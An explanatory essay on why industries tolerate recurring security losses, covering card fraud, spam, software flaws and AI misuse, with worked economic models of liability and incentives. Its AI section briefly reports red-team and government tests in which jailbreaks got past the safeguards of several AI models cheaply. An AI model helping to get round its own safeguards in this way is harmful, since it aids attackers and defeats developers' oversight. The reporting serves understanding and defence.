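# When industries tolerate chronic security failure: card fraud, spam, software flaws and AI misuse

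## What it means for an industry to tolerate security losses

Industries that handle money, messages or software suffer losses from deliberate attacks every year. Thieves pay with stolen card numbers, bulk senders fill inboxes with junk, and intruders exploit flaws in programs that millions of people use. Some of these losses have lasted for decades, although the firms count them, understand how they arise and have tools that would reduce them. Researchers began to study this pattern as an economic problem around 2000. In the *Economics* chapter of a textbook on security engineering, Anderson (2020) describes how persistent failures that had looked irrational began to make sense once researchers examined the incentives of the people involved.

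A tolerated-loss regime is a lasting state in which an industry knows of a recurring security loss, treats the cost as a business expense or leaves it with customers, suppliers or third parties, and does not fully use the available countermeasures. Ideally, the industry knows enough about the loss to put a figure on it. A single disaster does not count, because the loss must recur. A loss that nobody could reduce does not count either, because it makes little sense to say that an industry tolerates it.

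Tolerance under this definition may or may not be a mistake. A shop behaves sensibly if it accepts some shoplifting because a guard in every aisle would cost more than the stolen goods. A regime can also arise without anyone choosing it. Risk managers use a similar term, "risk tolerance", for the level of risk one organisation is willing to take on, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, observe that AI companies often set theirs implicitly, through everyday policies and practices. A whole industry can drift into a regime in the same way, as each firm makes defensible choices about its own budget.

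### Four cases

Payment card fraud has the best figures. Attackers use a lost, stolen or counterfeit card at a physical terminal (card-present fraud), or use someone else's card details to buy things online, by phone or by post (card-not-present fraud). The banks that issue cards, the card networks, the payment processors and the shops could all do something to stop them. Network rules decide whether the bank or the shop bears a given loss, and cardholders lose time and sometimes money. Sullivan (2014), in *Controlling Security Risk and Fraud in Payment Systems*, put unauthorised transactions on US debit and credit cards in 2012 at $3.8 billion. That was 0.0921 percent of the value of purchases, or about nine cents per $100 spent. Britain lost about seven cents per $100 in the same year and Australia about five. The figures are old, and the countries differ in how people shop, but the gap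 suggests that a lower American rate was technically possible.

Email spam is unsolicited mail sent in bulk. Many senders work through botnets, networks of computers they have infected without the owners' knowledge. Owners could clean infected machines, internet providers could disconnect them, and email services can filter what arrives. Recipients and email services bear most of the nuisance and expense. Moore and Anderson (2011), in *Economics and Internet Security*, note that a botnet infection typically does more harm to other computers than to the one it infects, so the owner has little reason to act.

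A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an intruder make a program do something its maker did not intend. Criminals and state agencies look for such flaws, and their attacks hurt users and, often, the users' own customers. Makers could find more flaws before release, and users could install fixes sooner. Anderson says makers hold back because the longer a firm searches its code for subtle bugs, the longer it must spend fixing them, and automated tools may turn up thousands more and delay the product by months.

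AI misuse, the newest of the four, means using an AI model to cause harm on purpose. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past the safeguards meant to stop harmful answers. A researcher may jailbreak a model without harming anyone, and a fraudster may not need a jailbreak, since no safeguard would block a request for the polite business letter he uses to defraud a pensioner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers including suspected state-sponsored groups, ordinary criminals, spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. Their targets included people looking for a partner on fake dating apps and dissidents under surveillance. A model's developer can defend against misuse by training the model to refuse, by running safety classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous) and by closing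 accounts. The victims usually have no dealings with the developer.

The four marks can be applied to AI misuse, which developers and governments certainly know about. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In spring 2026, auditors at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, covertly tested four of the most used AI platforms. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), they got past the safeguards of all four with common techniques and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. Developers also expect jailbreaks to continue: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading them much as the software industry grades its flaws (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 2026).

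Unused countermeasures exist too. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to see what it would cost an attacker to obtain reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two models held and the other two broke for under $300 each. FAR.AI then drew up a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that some developers already run, so the weaker firms were doing without protection that their competitors had shown to be practical. (The government auditors tried different kinds of attack, and a model could pass one test and fail the other.)

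AI misuse only partly fits this pattern. Nobody has a loss figure for it comparable to basis points of card spending, and Bengio and colleagues found only limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-enabled crime is. The number of banned accounts measures the misuse a developer caught, which may not track the harm done. The practice is also only a few years old. AI misuse could therefore become a tolerated-loss regime, but it is not yet clear whether it will.

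### Private optimum, social optimum and externality

A firm deciding how much to spend on security compares the cost of the next measure with the losses it would prevent for the firm. The firm stops when another dollar of spending would save it less than a dollar, which is the private optimum. The social optimum is found by the same comparison, but with everyone's losses included.

The two coincide when the defender bears all the consequences of its carelessness. Sullivan calls these "ideal conditions" and lists four ways payments fall short of them: failures harm innocent parties, the participant who suffers often can't fix the weakness, buyers can't judge the quality of security products, and some protections work only if many parties adopt them.

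An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose choice caused it. Pollution is the standard example, and Anderson compares network insecurity to it because people who connect insecure machines to the internet do not bear the full consequences. Bengio and colleagues describe the same failure in AI. When a system enables someone to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the developer does not bear.

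*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical study of firms that deploy AI agents, distinguishes a firm's losses from society's. If a breach occurs with probability *p* and costs the firm *L*, the firm's expected loss is *p·L*. If outsiders lose a further *e* dollars for each dollar the firm loses, society's expected loss is *(1 + e)·p·L*. The study concludes that a firm that ignores outsiders' losses will deploy at least as much AI as would be best for society, and sometimes more.

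### A worked model

The size of the effect is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that an industry's expected yearly loss depends on its security spending *s*, both in millions of dollars, as

L(s) = 100·exp(−s/10).

In this example with invented numbers, an industry that spends nothing on security loses $100 million a year. Each additional $6.9 million of spending halves the remaining loss, so early measures save far more than later ones. The defender bears a share *a* of the loss and other people bear the rest. It chooses its spending, *s*, to minimize its own total cost, *s + a·L(s)*, where *L(s)* is the loss that remains after that spending.

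At any level of spending *s*, one more dollar reduces the total loss by *L(s)/10* dollars, and the defender keeps a fraction *a* of that saving. The defender stops spending when its share of the saving falls to one dollar. At that point the remaining loss is *10/a*, and the defender has spent *10·ln(10a)*.

| Share of loss borne by defender | Security spending | Remaining loss | Defender's bill | Cost to others | Total cost to society |
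|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 23.0 | 10.0 | 33.0 | 0 | 33.0 |
| 0.5 | 16.1 | 20.0 | 26.1 | 10.0 | 36.1 |
| 0.3 | 11.0 | 33.3 | 21.0 | 23.3 | 44.3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

*All amounts in $ million a year.*

A defender that bears the whole loss spends $23.0 million on security and still loses $10 million. That remaining loss is efficient, because halving it would cost another $6.9 million and save only $5 million. If the defender's share of the loss drops to 0.3, its spending falls to $11.0 million, the loss rises to $33.3 million, and the total cost to society rises from $33.0 million to $44.3 million. The defender's own cost falls from $33.0 million to $21.0 million, so it sees no sign of a problem in its accounts. At a share of 0.1 or less, the defender spends nothing, because even the first dollar of security, which prevents ten dollars of loss, saves the defender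 at most one dollar.

The size of a loss therefore does not show whether the loss is wasteful. In a second industry with weaker security tools, the 10 in the formula might become 33.3. A defender there that bears the whole loss will spend $36.6 million and still lose $33.3 million, which is the best anyone can do in that industry. The careless defender in the table loses the same amount, but does so because someone else pays.

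The model above leaves out that a defender can earn less when its customers bear the losses. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI provider that sells access to competing firms. In the main version, only those firms suffer when the AI misbehaves. Contrary to the reasoning above, the provider still invests in safety, because a safer AI is worth more to its customers and it can bargain for higher fees. It may invest too little, since it captures only part of the value it creates. Tsoy's examples are lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, which damages the agency. The mechanism depends on the injured party being a customer, so it does not cover people defrauded with the help of an AI, who pay no access fee and cannot bargain with the provider.

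### Why the state can last

An arrangement is in equilibrium when no party can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. An arrangement can meet this test and still be wasteful, as the defender with a share of 0.3 shows. If it raised its spending to the socially best $23.0 million, its own costs would rise by $5.0 million while other people saved $16.3 million. In principle the others could pay the defender to do this and everyone would be better off, but they are scattered strangers, many of whom do not know they bear the cost.

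Competition can keep firms from improving security even when they would all prefer to. Anderson describes the prisoners' dilemma, in which two suspects get one year each if both stay silent and three years each if both confess; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets six. Whatever the other does, each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, so both confess and serve three years. Firms face the same dilemma over security spending when a careful firm loses customers to a careless one. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

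Some industries stay insecure for a milder reason, which is that each participant waits for others to move first. A bank gains little from issuing chip cards while shops lack terminals to read them, and a shop gains little from a terminal while its customers carry no chip cards. The secure arrangement would also be stable once enough participants had adopted it, so the difficulty is in reaching that point. Moore and Anderson give the same explanation for the slow spread of secure versions of basic internet protocols, which do little for an adopter until many others have joined. The protocols that succeeded generally gave each adopter some immediate benefit.

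Uncertainty can have a similar effect even without an externality. In a model by Böhme and Moore, summarised by Moore and Anderson, a single defender owns everything at risk but does not know which weakness attackers will find cheapest to exploit. If the defender can invest repeatedly, it may do best to protect a few things, wait for attacks and then repair what failed. Liability would not change its incentives, because it already bears all the losses.

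These equilibria can outlast the technology around them. Anderson reports that patterns of cybercrime stayed stable through the 2010s even as phones replaced laptops and servers moved to the cloud. Equilibria can also end, usually when a law, a contract or a new product changes what each party stands to gain.

### Where the explanations divide

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that some loss will remain. Sharma, a researcher quoted by Communications of the ACM, called it "common wisdom in security that no system is perfect" and said the question was how much effort a jailbreak takes. People disagree about what that loss means, and most of the disagreement is about the assumptions in the formula above.

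One dispute is whether the loss is worth preventing. The formula counts only the money the defender spends on security, but countermeasures also decline honest customers' cards, send wanted mail to the junk folder and block legitimate questions to AI models. The more these errors harm legitimate users, the more loss it is sensible to accept.

Another question is who bears the loss, represented by *a* in the model. If defenders already bear most of it, tolerating a persistent loss is probably sensible, but if they bear little of it, its persistence is evidence of waste. For AI, even the law hasn't settled who is liable, because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

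The formula also treats attackers as a fixed hazard, like the weather, but attackers adapt. When British banks began to require a PIN in place of a signature, fraud in shops fell, while fraud at foreign cash machines and card-not-present fraud rose steeply. This movement of attackers to a less protected target is called displacement. If displacement is complete, spending to protect one target does not reduce total losses. If moving is expensive for attackers, even an imperfect defence can drive many of them out of business.

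Lastly, the formula gives only an expected, or average, loss and sets no limit on how much an industry can lose in a single year. If actual losses stay close to the average, an industry can budget for them and use one year's losses to decide how much to spend the next. It cannot do so if rare, very large events make up much of the expected total. Several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies could not have worked out the value of that protection from any record of past losses.

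## The case that accepting some loss is the sensible choice

The simplest explanation for a lasting security loss is that preventing more of it would cost more than it saved. People who work in payments tend to take this for granted. In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, the writer Patrick McKenzie calls crime rates a policy choice. A card company could reduce fraud by making its cards harder to get and use, but it chooses not to because easy cards attract customers. *The Tradeoffs Edition* (Brier, 2024) quotes a passage in which McKenzie lists fraud with rent, salaries and advertising as a necessary expense. His *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes*, from the newsletter Bits about Money, adds that fraud shows up in a financial firm's accounts every quarter, so a firm that handles it badly soon finds out.

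### Card fraud as a running cost

Payment cards illustrate this view best. *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), from the trade publication Nilson Report, put worldwide card fraud at $33.41 billion in 2024, on purchases and cash withdrawals of $51.92 trillion. That is 6.43 cents per $100, down from 6.58 cents the year before. Nilson projects annual losses of $41.06 billion in 2030 and $48.50 billion in 2034, 45 percent more than in 2024, with a ten-year total of $407.6 billion. It also projects that card volume will grow faster than fraud, and its figures for 2034 work out to a lower rate of about 5.7 cents per $100.

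Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy $100 headphones online. Before the payment goes through, fraud-scoring software compares it with the cardholder's habits and with known fraud to estimate how likely it is to be genuine. The bank then approves the payment, refuses it or asks for further proof. If the bank approves it and the cardholder later spots the charge, the bank refunds the cardholder. Under the card network's rules, the bank can often recover the money from the shop through a chargeback, which the shop can contest with evidence such as a delivery record. No one has to catch the thief to settle the charge, and either the bank or the shop bears the $100 loss.

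Banks recover card fraud losses through fees, and shops recover them through prices. According to the Nilson Report, American merchants paid $172.05 billion in processing fees on $11.24 trillion of card purchases in 2023, or about $1.53 per $100. Fraud on American cards was roughly ten cents per $100 in 2024. The fees also cover processing, credit and customer rewards, and a shop that loses money to a chargeback has to recover it through its own prices. Still, fraud losses are small compared with what the parties already pay to use the system.

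While tolerating some fraud, the card industry has kept working to reduce it. It has added PINs, chips, encryption and tokens that stand in for the card number, and the Nilson Report credits AI tools with much of the recent improvement. The national figures are harder to reconcile with the idea that everyone has found the right level of fraud. The United States had 26 percent of card volume in 2024 and 42 percent of the fraud, which implies a rate about twice that of the rest of the world. The Nilson Report points to heavy online shopping. Australia's rate in the 2025 financial year was about 7.2 cents per $100, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*. As with Sullivan's figures for 2012, differences in shopping habits may explain part of the gap.

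### What a stricter rule costs

Fraud scoring lets some thieves through and refuses some honest customers, an error the industry calls a false decline. A shop that tightens its rules lets fewer thieves through but refuses more honest customers.

Suppose a shop is considering a stricter fraud rule. The rule would stop 200 frauds of $100 each, saving $20,000. It would also refuse 5,000 good purchases of $100 each, which at a 10 percent margin would cost the shop $50,000 in profit. The shop would be $30,000 worse off, so a sensible owner would accept the 200 frauds.

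With these numbers, one fraud costs as much as ten lost sales. A rule is worth having only if it refuses fewer than ten good customers for each thief it stops, and this one refuses 25. For a single order, the shop should accept any purchase with less than a one-in-eleven chance of being fraudulent. Whether the rule is worthwhile also depends on what refused customers do next. If 60 percent of them paid another way, the shop would lose only $20,000 from refusals and the rule would break even. If many never came back, the shop would lose more than these numbers suggest.

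Merchants weigh fraud reduction against cost and customer experience. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) presents a survey of 1,278 people who manage payments and fraud for online merchants. The share who named low operating costs as their top priority in fraud management rose from 10 percent in 2024 to 29 percent, and about equal shares now put cost, fraud reduction and customer experience first. In the latest year, the average fraud rate by order rose from 3.0 to 3.5 percent, and more merchants reported high rates of false declines. (These are merchants' own figures for online orders, so they are not comparable with the 6.43 cents above.) The survey drew more heavily on Europe and Latin America than before, which may explain some of the change.

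In the survey, members of the Merchant Risk Council, a trade body of mostly large firms, reported less fraud and refused fewer orders than other large merchants. Only 13 percent of them put cost first. They may sell different goods to different customers, but their results complicate the argument because better data and tools can probably reduce both missed fraud and wrongly refused orders. The calculation with 200 frauds and 5,000 lost sales is right for one scoring system, and a shop that never tries a better one could keep accepting a loss it could avoid.

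### A ceiling on sensible spending

The best-known theory of how much to spend on security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a firm protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. An attack comes with probability *t*. If the firm spends nothing extra, the attack succeeds with probability *v* and costs the firm *λ*. Writing *L* for *t·λ*, the expected loss is *v·L*. Spending *z* lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S(z, v)*, and the firm chooses *z* to make its net benefit as large as possible:

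[v − S(z, v)]·L − z.

Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always helps, but by less and less, and that no finite sum removes the risk entirely. The level of spending that is best for the firm itself therefore leaves some risk. For two broad families of *S*, the probability of a breach as a function of spending, they prove that the best spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 percent, and it is often well below that. In one of their examples, a firm with an expected loss of $400,000 should spend $100,000.

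They also found cases in which the firm should spend nothing on protecting its most vulnerable assets. With one family of *S* and a potential loss of $400,000, spending nothing is best when fewer than about 10 percent of attacks would succeed, and also when more than about 70 percent would. For example, news that a company wants to sell a division can leak through so many employees and contacts that even mild protection may cost too much.

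Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, extended the 37 percent result to any case where each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. Let *E* be the expected loss with no spending and *R* the loss that remains at the best level of spending, *z*. The last dollar spent there removes one dollar of loss, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so *E* is at least *R·exp(z/R)*. It follows that

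z/E ≤ (z/R)·exp(−z/R) ≤ 1/e,

because *w·exp(−w)* is never greater than 1/e. Lelarge's condition is reasonable for a firm that buys the best-value protections first, if each protection works independently of the others.

Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on security spending fails when the last part of a defence does the most good. Suppose a threat carries an expected loss of $100, and each dollar spent removes the same amount of risk until, at $90, the threat is gone. The firm should spend the whole $90. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives examples that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions and in which a firm should spend up to 50 percent of the expected loss. When Willemson relaxed one technical condition on the smoothness of *S*, the share could get arbitrarily close to 100 percent. Kjell Hausken had already exceeded the ceiling by dropping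 the assumption of diminishing returns.

A bigger problem is that Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of attack fixed, though attackers may respond to the defence. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the attacker also weighs costs against gains, and a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. The spending Gordon and Loeb recommend is too low over broad ranges of vulnerability because their model leaves out the value of making an attack unprofitable.

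The 37 percent figure is therefore a poor rule for setting a budget. The more modest conclusion, that a firm should stop spending before it has removed every risk, is sounder, but Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model. The model assumes a risk-neutral firm, meaning one that treats a certain loss of $50,000 as equivalent to a 50 percent chance of losing $100,000, and they say this is unrealistic for a catastrophe.

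### Waiting to see what attackers choose

Gordon and Loeb's model assumes that a firm knows its odds of a breach, which few real defenders do. Böhme and Moore's iterated weakest link model drops that assumption and treats the defender as uncertain.

In each round of the model, the attacker strikes the cheapest unguarded point, provided that the gain exceeds the cost of the attack. The defender sees which point was attacked and can pay to guard it from then on. The attacker then moves to the cheapest point still open, and gives up once every open point would cost more to attack than it would yield. The defender may by then have guarded only a few points.

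An example with invented numbers shows why waiting can save money. A firm has ten weak points, and guarding each one costs $1 million a year. Only three are cheap enough to attack to be worth an attacker's while, but the firm doesn't know which. A successful attack costs the firm $3 million, and there is at most one a year.

| Year | Points guarded | Cost of guarding | Loss from attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
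| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

*A firm that waits for each attack and then guards the point. All amounts in $ million.*

Waiting costs $18 million over the five years. Guarding all ten points from the start would cost $50 million, most of it spent on points that no attacker wanted. A firm that knew in advance which three points attackers would target would pay $15 million, so learning this from the attacks cost only $3 million.

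This firm bears all of its losses and is following the cheaper plan. Yet an outsider who looked at it in its second year would find nine open weaknesses and a recent break-in, and might well call it negligent. This matters because visible, repeated failure is often the main evidence that an industry spends too little.

Guarding everything from the start would be cheaper if each attack cost more than about $13.7 million. Waiting for an attack before adding defenses also makes sense only if the firm notices the attack, survives it and can close the gap before the next one. Card fraud usually meets these conditions, since a bank that loses money to a new trick can change its scoring rules the same week.

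### The price of users' time

Following security advice also takes users' time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who ignore the advice are behaving rationally, though experts had tended to see them as lazy or ignorant. Herley valued users' time at twice the minimum wage of $7.25, which made one hour from each of the about 180 million American adults online worth $2.6 billion.

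Phishing, in which a fake website or message tricks people into giving away a password, cost Americans about $60 million a year by Herley's estimate, or 33 cents per person online. Advice that stopped every phishing attack would therefore be worth at most 2.6 minutes of each user's time a year, valued at the minimum wage. Learning to read web addresses takes far longer and stops only some attacks. In a second example, an attack hits 1 percent of users each year and each victim loses ten hours putting things right. A precaution against it wastes more time than it saves if it takes the average user more than 0.98 seconds a day.

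The weak point in Herley's argument is the loss figure. Phishing may have cost only $60 million partly because some people were already careful, and losses could grow if everyone stopped being careful. Herley acknowledged that there was little data on which precautions prevent harm. The figure does include banks' losses as well as customers', so the conclusion doesn't depend on leaving out the money banks refunded.

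In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested whether people make this calculation. They recruited 150 online workers to use a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. They told each participant the chance of being hacked, which was 1, 20 or 50 percent, and offered a login code by text message that would block either 50 or 90 percent of attacks. They timed the extra logins and priced the time at each person's estimated wage. About half the participants made the choice that left them better off. Participants did so more often when the risk was high, though many stuck with their first decision.

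Real users never see their odds on the screen, so they probably do worse than the experiment's participants. The experiment supports Herley's policy argument more than his account of user psychology. Redmiles and colleagues calculated that pushing everyone to use the codes could cost more than it saved, while persuading only people at higher risk, or with lower costs, could produce a gain.

### When tolerance is efficient

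All of these arguments depend on the kind of loss involved. Accepting a loss is efficient only under certain conditions.

- Each loss is small compared with what the defender can afford. Otherwise risk-neutrality fails, and waiting for the first attack becomes reckless.
- Losses are frequent, and largely independent of one another. A bank that expects 100,000 separate frauds a year will usually come within about 650 of that number, so it can budget. A firm that expects one disaster a century has a 90 percent chance of a quiet decade, which teaches it very little.
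- Someone can count them. Without a figure for the loss, nobody can tell whether another dollar of prevention is worth spending.
- They are reversible. A bank can put $100 back in an account, and the customer is then more or less where they started.
- Whoever decides how much to spend on security also bears the loss, together with the cost of refusing honest customers.

Card fraud meets the first four conditions fairly well, though large data thefts can compromise many cards at once, which weakens the assumption of independence. Researchers have begun to model attacks that come in bursts, as in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025). People disagree most about the last condition.

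### Costs left out of the sum

The main objection is that whoever does the sum often leaves out other people's costs. The shop with the stricter rule counted its own $20,000 of fraud and its own $50,000 of lost profit. It had no reason to count the costs to the 200 cardholders whose numbers the thieves used, or to the 5,000 customers it refused. If each cardholder spent ten hours on the phone and filling in forms, at Herley's $14.50 an hour, that would add $29,000 to the benefit of the rule. The total benefit would be $49,000 against a cost of $50,000, so a rule that looked like an obvious mistake would nearly break even. But five minutes of embarrassment and finding a second card would cost the refused customers about $6,000 in total, raising the cost of the rule to about $56,000.

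Networks make the problem worse, because one careless user can infect others. Lelarge, whose proof supports the 37 percent ceiling for a firm on its own, also modelled many connected users who each choose how much to protect themselves. In his model, they always invested less than would be best for the group. So a user can follow the Gordon–Loeb rule and still spend too little for the group.

Defenders of tolerance reply that competition and refunds return many of these costs to the firm. In the United States, Herley explains, federal rules limit a customer's liability for an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days of discovering it. Banks such as Wells Fargo promised to refund the full amount, so the bank that sets the security rules also pays for the fraud. Customers can also leave a bank that is slow to refund them or a shop that keeps refusing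 their cards. Herley quotes PayPal's security chief, who worried that phishing was damaging the brand as well as costing money. A firm that fears losing customers has a reason to care about harm missing from its fraud figures.

The reply is strongest for people who have an account with the firm and can tell whom to blame. Even they are rarely compensated for their time. The Nilson Report's press page lists a Washington Post story from June 2026 about a victim of 1,700 scam charges who had to fight to have them removed. The reply is weaker for shops, which bear part of the fraud losses on American debit cards and can hardly stop taking cards because they dislike the chargeback rules. Someone whose computer catches a virus from a stranger's machine gets no refund and has no firm to leave.

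## The case that losses persist because the wrong party pays

It makes sense to tolerate some fraud only if whoever sets the level of security also pays when it fails. In *The Economics of Information Security*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson and his colleague Tyler Moore argued that this is often not the case, and that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. Hospital directors and insurers, for example, buy medical record systems, and they care more about managing accounts and controlling costs than about patients' privacy.

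Proponents of this case accept that some level of insecurity is best, but Moore warns in *The Economics of Cybersecurity* that a party that escapes the losses will tend to choose the wrong level. In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore takes a remedy from tort law, the law of compensation for harm. Under this remedy, liability should rest with the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if someone else is more to blame.

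### Cash machines in Britain and America

The original example dates from the 1980s and early 1990s, when bank statements began to show cash machine withdrawals that customers had not made. In one American case, Dorothy Judd disputed several withdrawals and Citibank replied that she must have made them. The judge ruled that the bank could not treat its systems as infallible, because this put "an unmeetable burden of proof" on the customer. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* reports that, after the ruling, an American bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless it could prove the claim was attempted fraud.

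When customers complained, British banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) describes a woman in Hastings whose bank clerk issued an extra card for her account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank did not believe her, and the theft came to light only because the clerk confessed.

Anderson's explanation is moral hazard, the carelessness that grows when someone else will pay for the loss. A clerk who knew the bank would reject complaints had less reason to fear getting caught. Without central records of complaints, head office could not spot patterns of fraud. Staff usually stole from machines near the victim's home, and the banks took this as a sign that customers had been careless with their cards. One bank stopped requiring two people to control unissued cards and PINs, and its losses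 rose tenfold. Managers who saw the problem kept quiet to protect their careers.

Oddly, British banks seem to have bought more security equipment. They used hardware security modules, in effect computers in safes, to keep PINs away from their own programmers. Most American banks encrypted PINs in software. Anderson concluded that British banks wanted the modules mainly as evidence to use against customers in disputes. American banks had to refund the customer anyway, so they had little use for a device that did not prevent enough fraud to pay for itself. In riskier areas such as New York and Los Angeles, they used cameras at cash machines to settle disputes.

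British bankers said an American-style refund rule would bring an avalanche of false claims. In the United States, such claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year.

### How firm the comparison is

Anderson and Moore sum up the episode by writing that British banks "spent more on security and suffered more fraud". The evidence for both claims is thinner than the wording suggests. Anderson inferred the higher spending from the banks' purchases of security modules and gave no budgets. His 1993 study drew on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, victims' statements and published reports. He wrote there that the business impact of the losses was "rather hard to quantify".

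Later accounts make stronger claims. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, cited the 1993 study for the claim that American banks "suffered much less fraud", and Moore says British banks lost more per head of population than American banks. Neither gives loss figures for the two countries.

Anderson was also not a neutral observer. Anderson (2015) recalled in *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* serving as an expert witness in a case in which about 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds. But banks that turn complaints away undercount their errors, and the litigation brought out information that they had little reason to volunteer. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the official figure rose in stages to 1 in 34,000, about 44 times as high. Anderson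 guessed that the true rate was 1 in 10,000.

Factors other than liability also affected fraud. Italy had the worst card forgery, with losses of almost 0.5 percent of cash machine turnover. Anderson traced these losses to fake machines that recorded customers' PINs and to real machines with no live connection to the bank.

The individual cases are good evidence that some British banks grew careless when they could blame the customer, but they do not show how much more British banks lost. Anderson later added Norway and the Netherlands to the countries where customers bore the burden of proof, but four countries are still too few to rule out other causes. The legal question came up again with telephone and online banking, when the security consultant Gladman and co-authors warned that some banks' terms could make customers pay for transactions they had not authorised.

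### When everyone waits for someone else

A British bank could push losses onto its customers. The economist Hal Varian studied a different problem, in which many people share one system and each decides separately how much to protect it. In early 2000, attackers took over many computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson wrote that a computer owner might happily pay $100 to protect their own machine but would hardly pay $1 to stop others from using it against Amazon. Varian proposed that the operators of the networks the traffic came from should pay the cost of these attacks. The operators could then press their users to install protection or supply it themselves.

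Varian also modelled three ways individual efforts can combine. Security can depend on everyone's total effort, as when many testers search a program for flaws. It may also depend on the weakest defender, such as the one careless programmer who introduces a flaw, or on the best one, such as a skilled security architect. In each case, participants consider only their own benefit.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. Three firms share a network, and a breach would cost them $20,000, $50,000 and $100,000. The chance of a breach is *exp(−F/10)*, where *F* is the effective level of protection in thousands of dollars, so each extra $6,900 of protection halves the chance. *F* is the sum of the three firms' spending in the first case, the smallest amount in the second and the largest in the third. A firm that stands to lose *L* thousand dollars wants protection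 of *10·ln(L/10)*, which is 6.9, 16.1 and 23.0 for the three firms.

| Security depends on | What the firms spend | Chance of a breach | Total cost | Lowest achievable total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Largest loser 23.0, others 0 | 10% | 40.0 | 38.3 |
| Weakest defender | 6.9 each | 50% | 105.8 | 82.0 |
| Best defender | Largest loser 23.0, others 0 | 10% | 40.0 | 38.3 |

*Spending and costs in $ thousand. Total cost is spending plus expected losses for all three firms.*

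When security depends on the firms' total effort, the firm with the most to lose pays for everything and the other two free-ride, which is unfair but not very wasteful. When it depends on the weakest defender, the firm with the least to lose stops at $6,900, and the others gain nothing by going further. They could also get stuck at a lower level, since no firm benefits from spending more than the rest. When it depends on the best defender, there is a second stable outcome, in which the middle firm spends $16,100, the firm with the most to lose free-rides on it, and the chance of a breach is 20 percent.

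Adding a firm can make a breach less likely when security depends on total effort, and more likely when it depends on the weakest defender. A fourth firm that would lose $200,000 in a breach would cut the chance of one to 5 percent in the first case, while a fourth firm that would lose only $15,000 would raise it to 67 percent in the second. Anderson and Moore concluded from Varian's result that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, but better, programmers.

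Free-riding sometimes does little damage. Moore and Anderson describe later models in which participants can also limit their own losses, for example by keeping backups, or in which attackers harm only the least protected. In many of these models, the outcome is only slightly worse than the best possible one. The harm from a misaligned incentive depends on how the defences interact, so it has to be assessed separately for each industry.

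### Who pays for debit card fraud

The best recent figures on who bears card fraud come from the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. It covers fraud on debit and prepaid cards from 166 large American issuers, mostly banks with assets of at least $10 billion, and leaves out cash machine withdrawals. Losses rose from 7.8 basis points of spending in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023, or from about 8 cents per $100 to about 18. (The Nilson Report's lower American rate also covers credit cards and cash withdrawals.)

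| | Loss in 2011 | Share in 2011 | Loss in 2023 | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuers | 4.7 | 59.8% | 5.0 | 28.3% |
| Merchants | 3.0 | 38.3% | 8.8 | 49.9% |
| Cardholders | 0.1 | under 1.8% | 3.8 | 21.8% |
| Total | 7.8 | 100% | 17.6 | 100% |

*Losses in basis points of the value of purchases.*

Issuers' losses hardly changed as a proportion of spending, and nearly all of the increase fell on merchants and cardholders. Anderson's argument predicts this, because issuers that bear little of the extra loss have little reason to stop it. Their 28 percent share is close to the 30 percent case in the first section's model, where the defender spends less than half of what would be best for society. But merchants can also prevent fraud, so the model does not apply directly.

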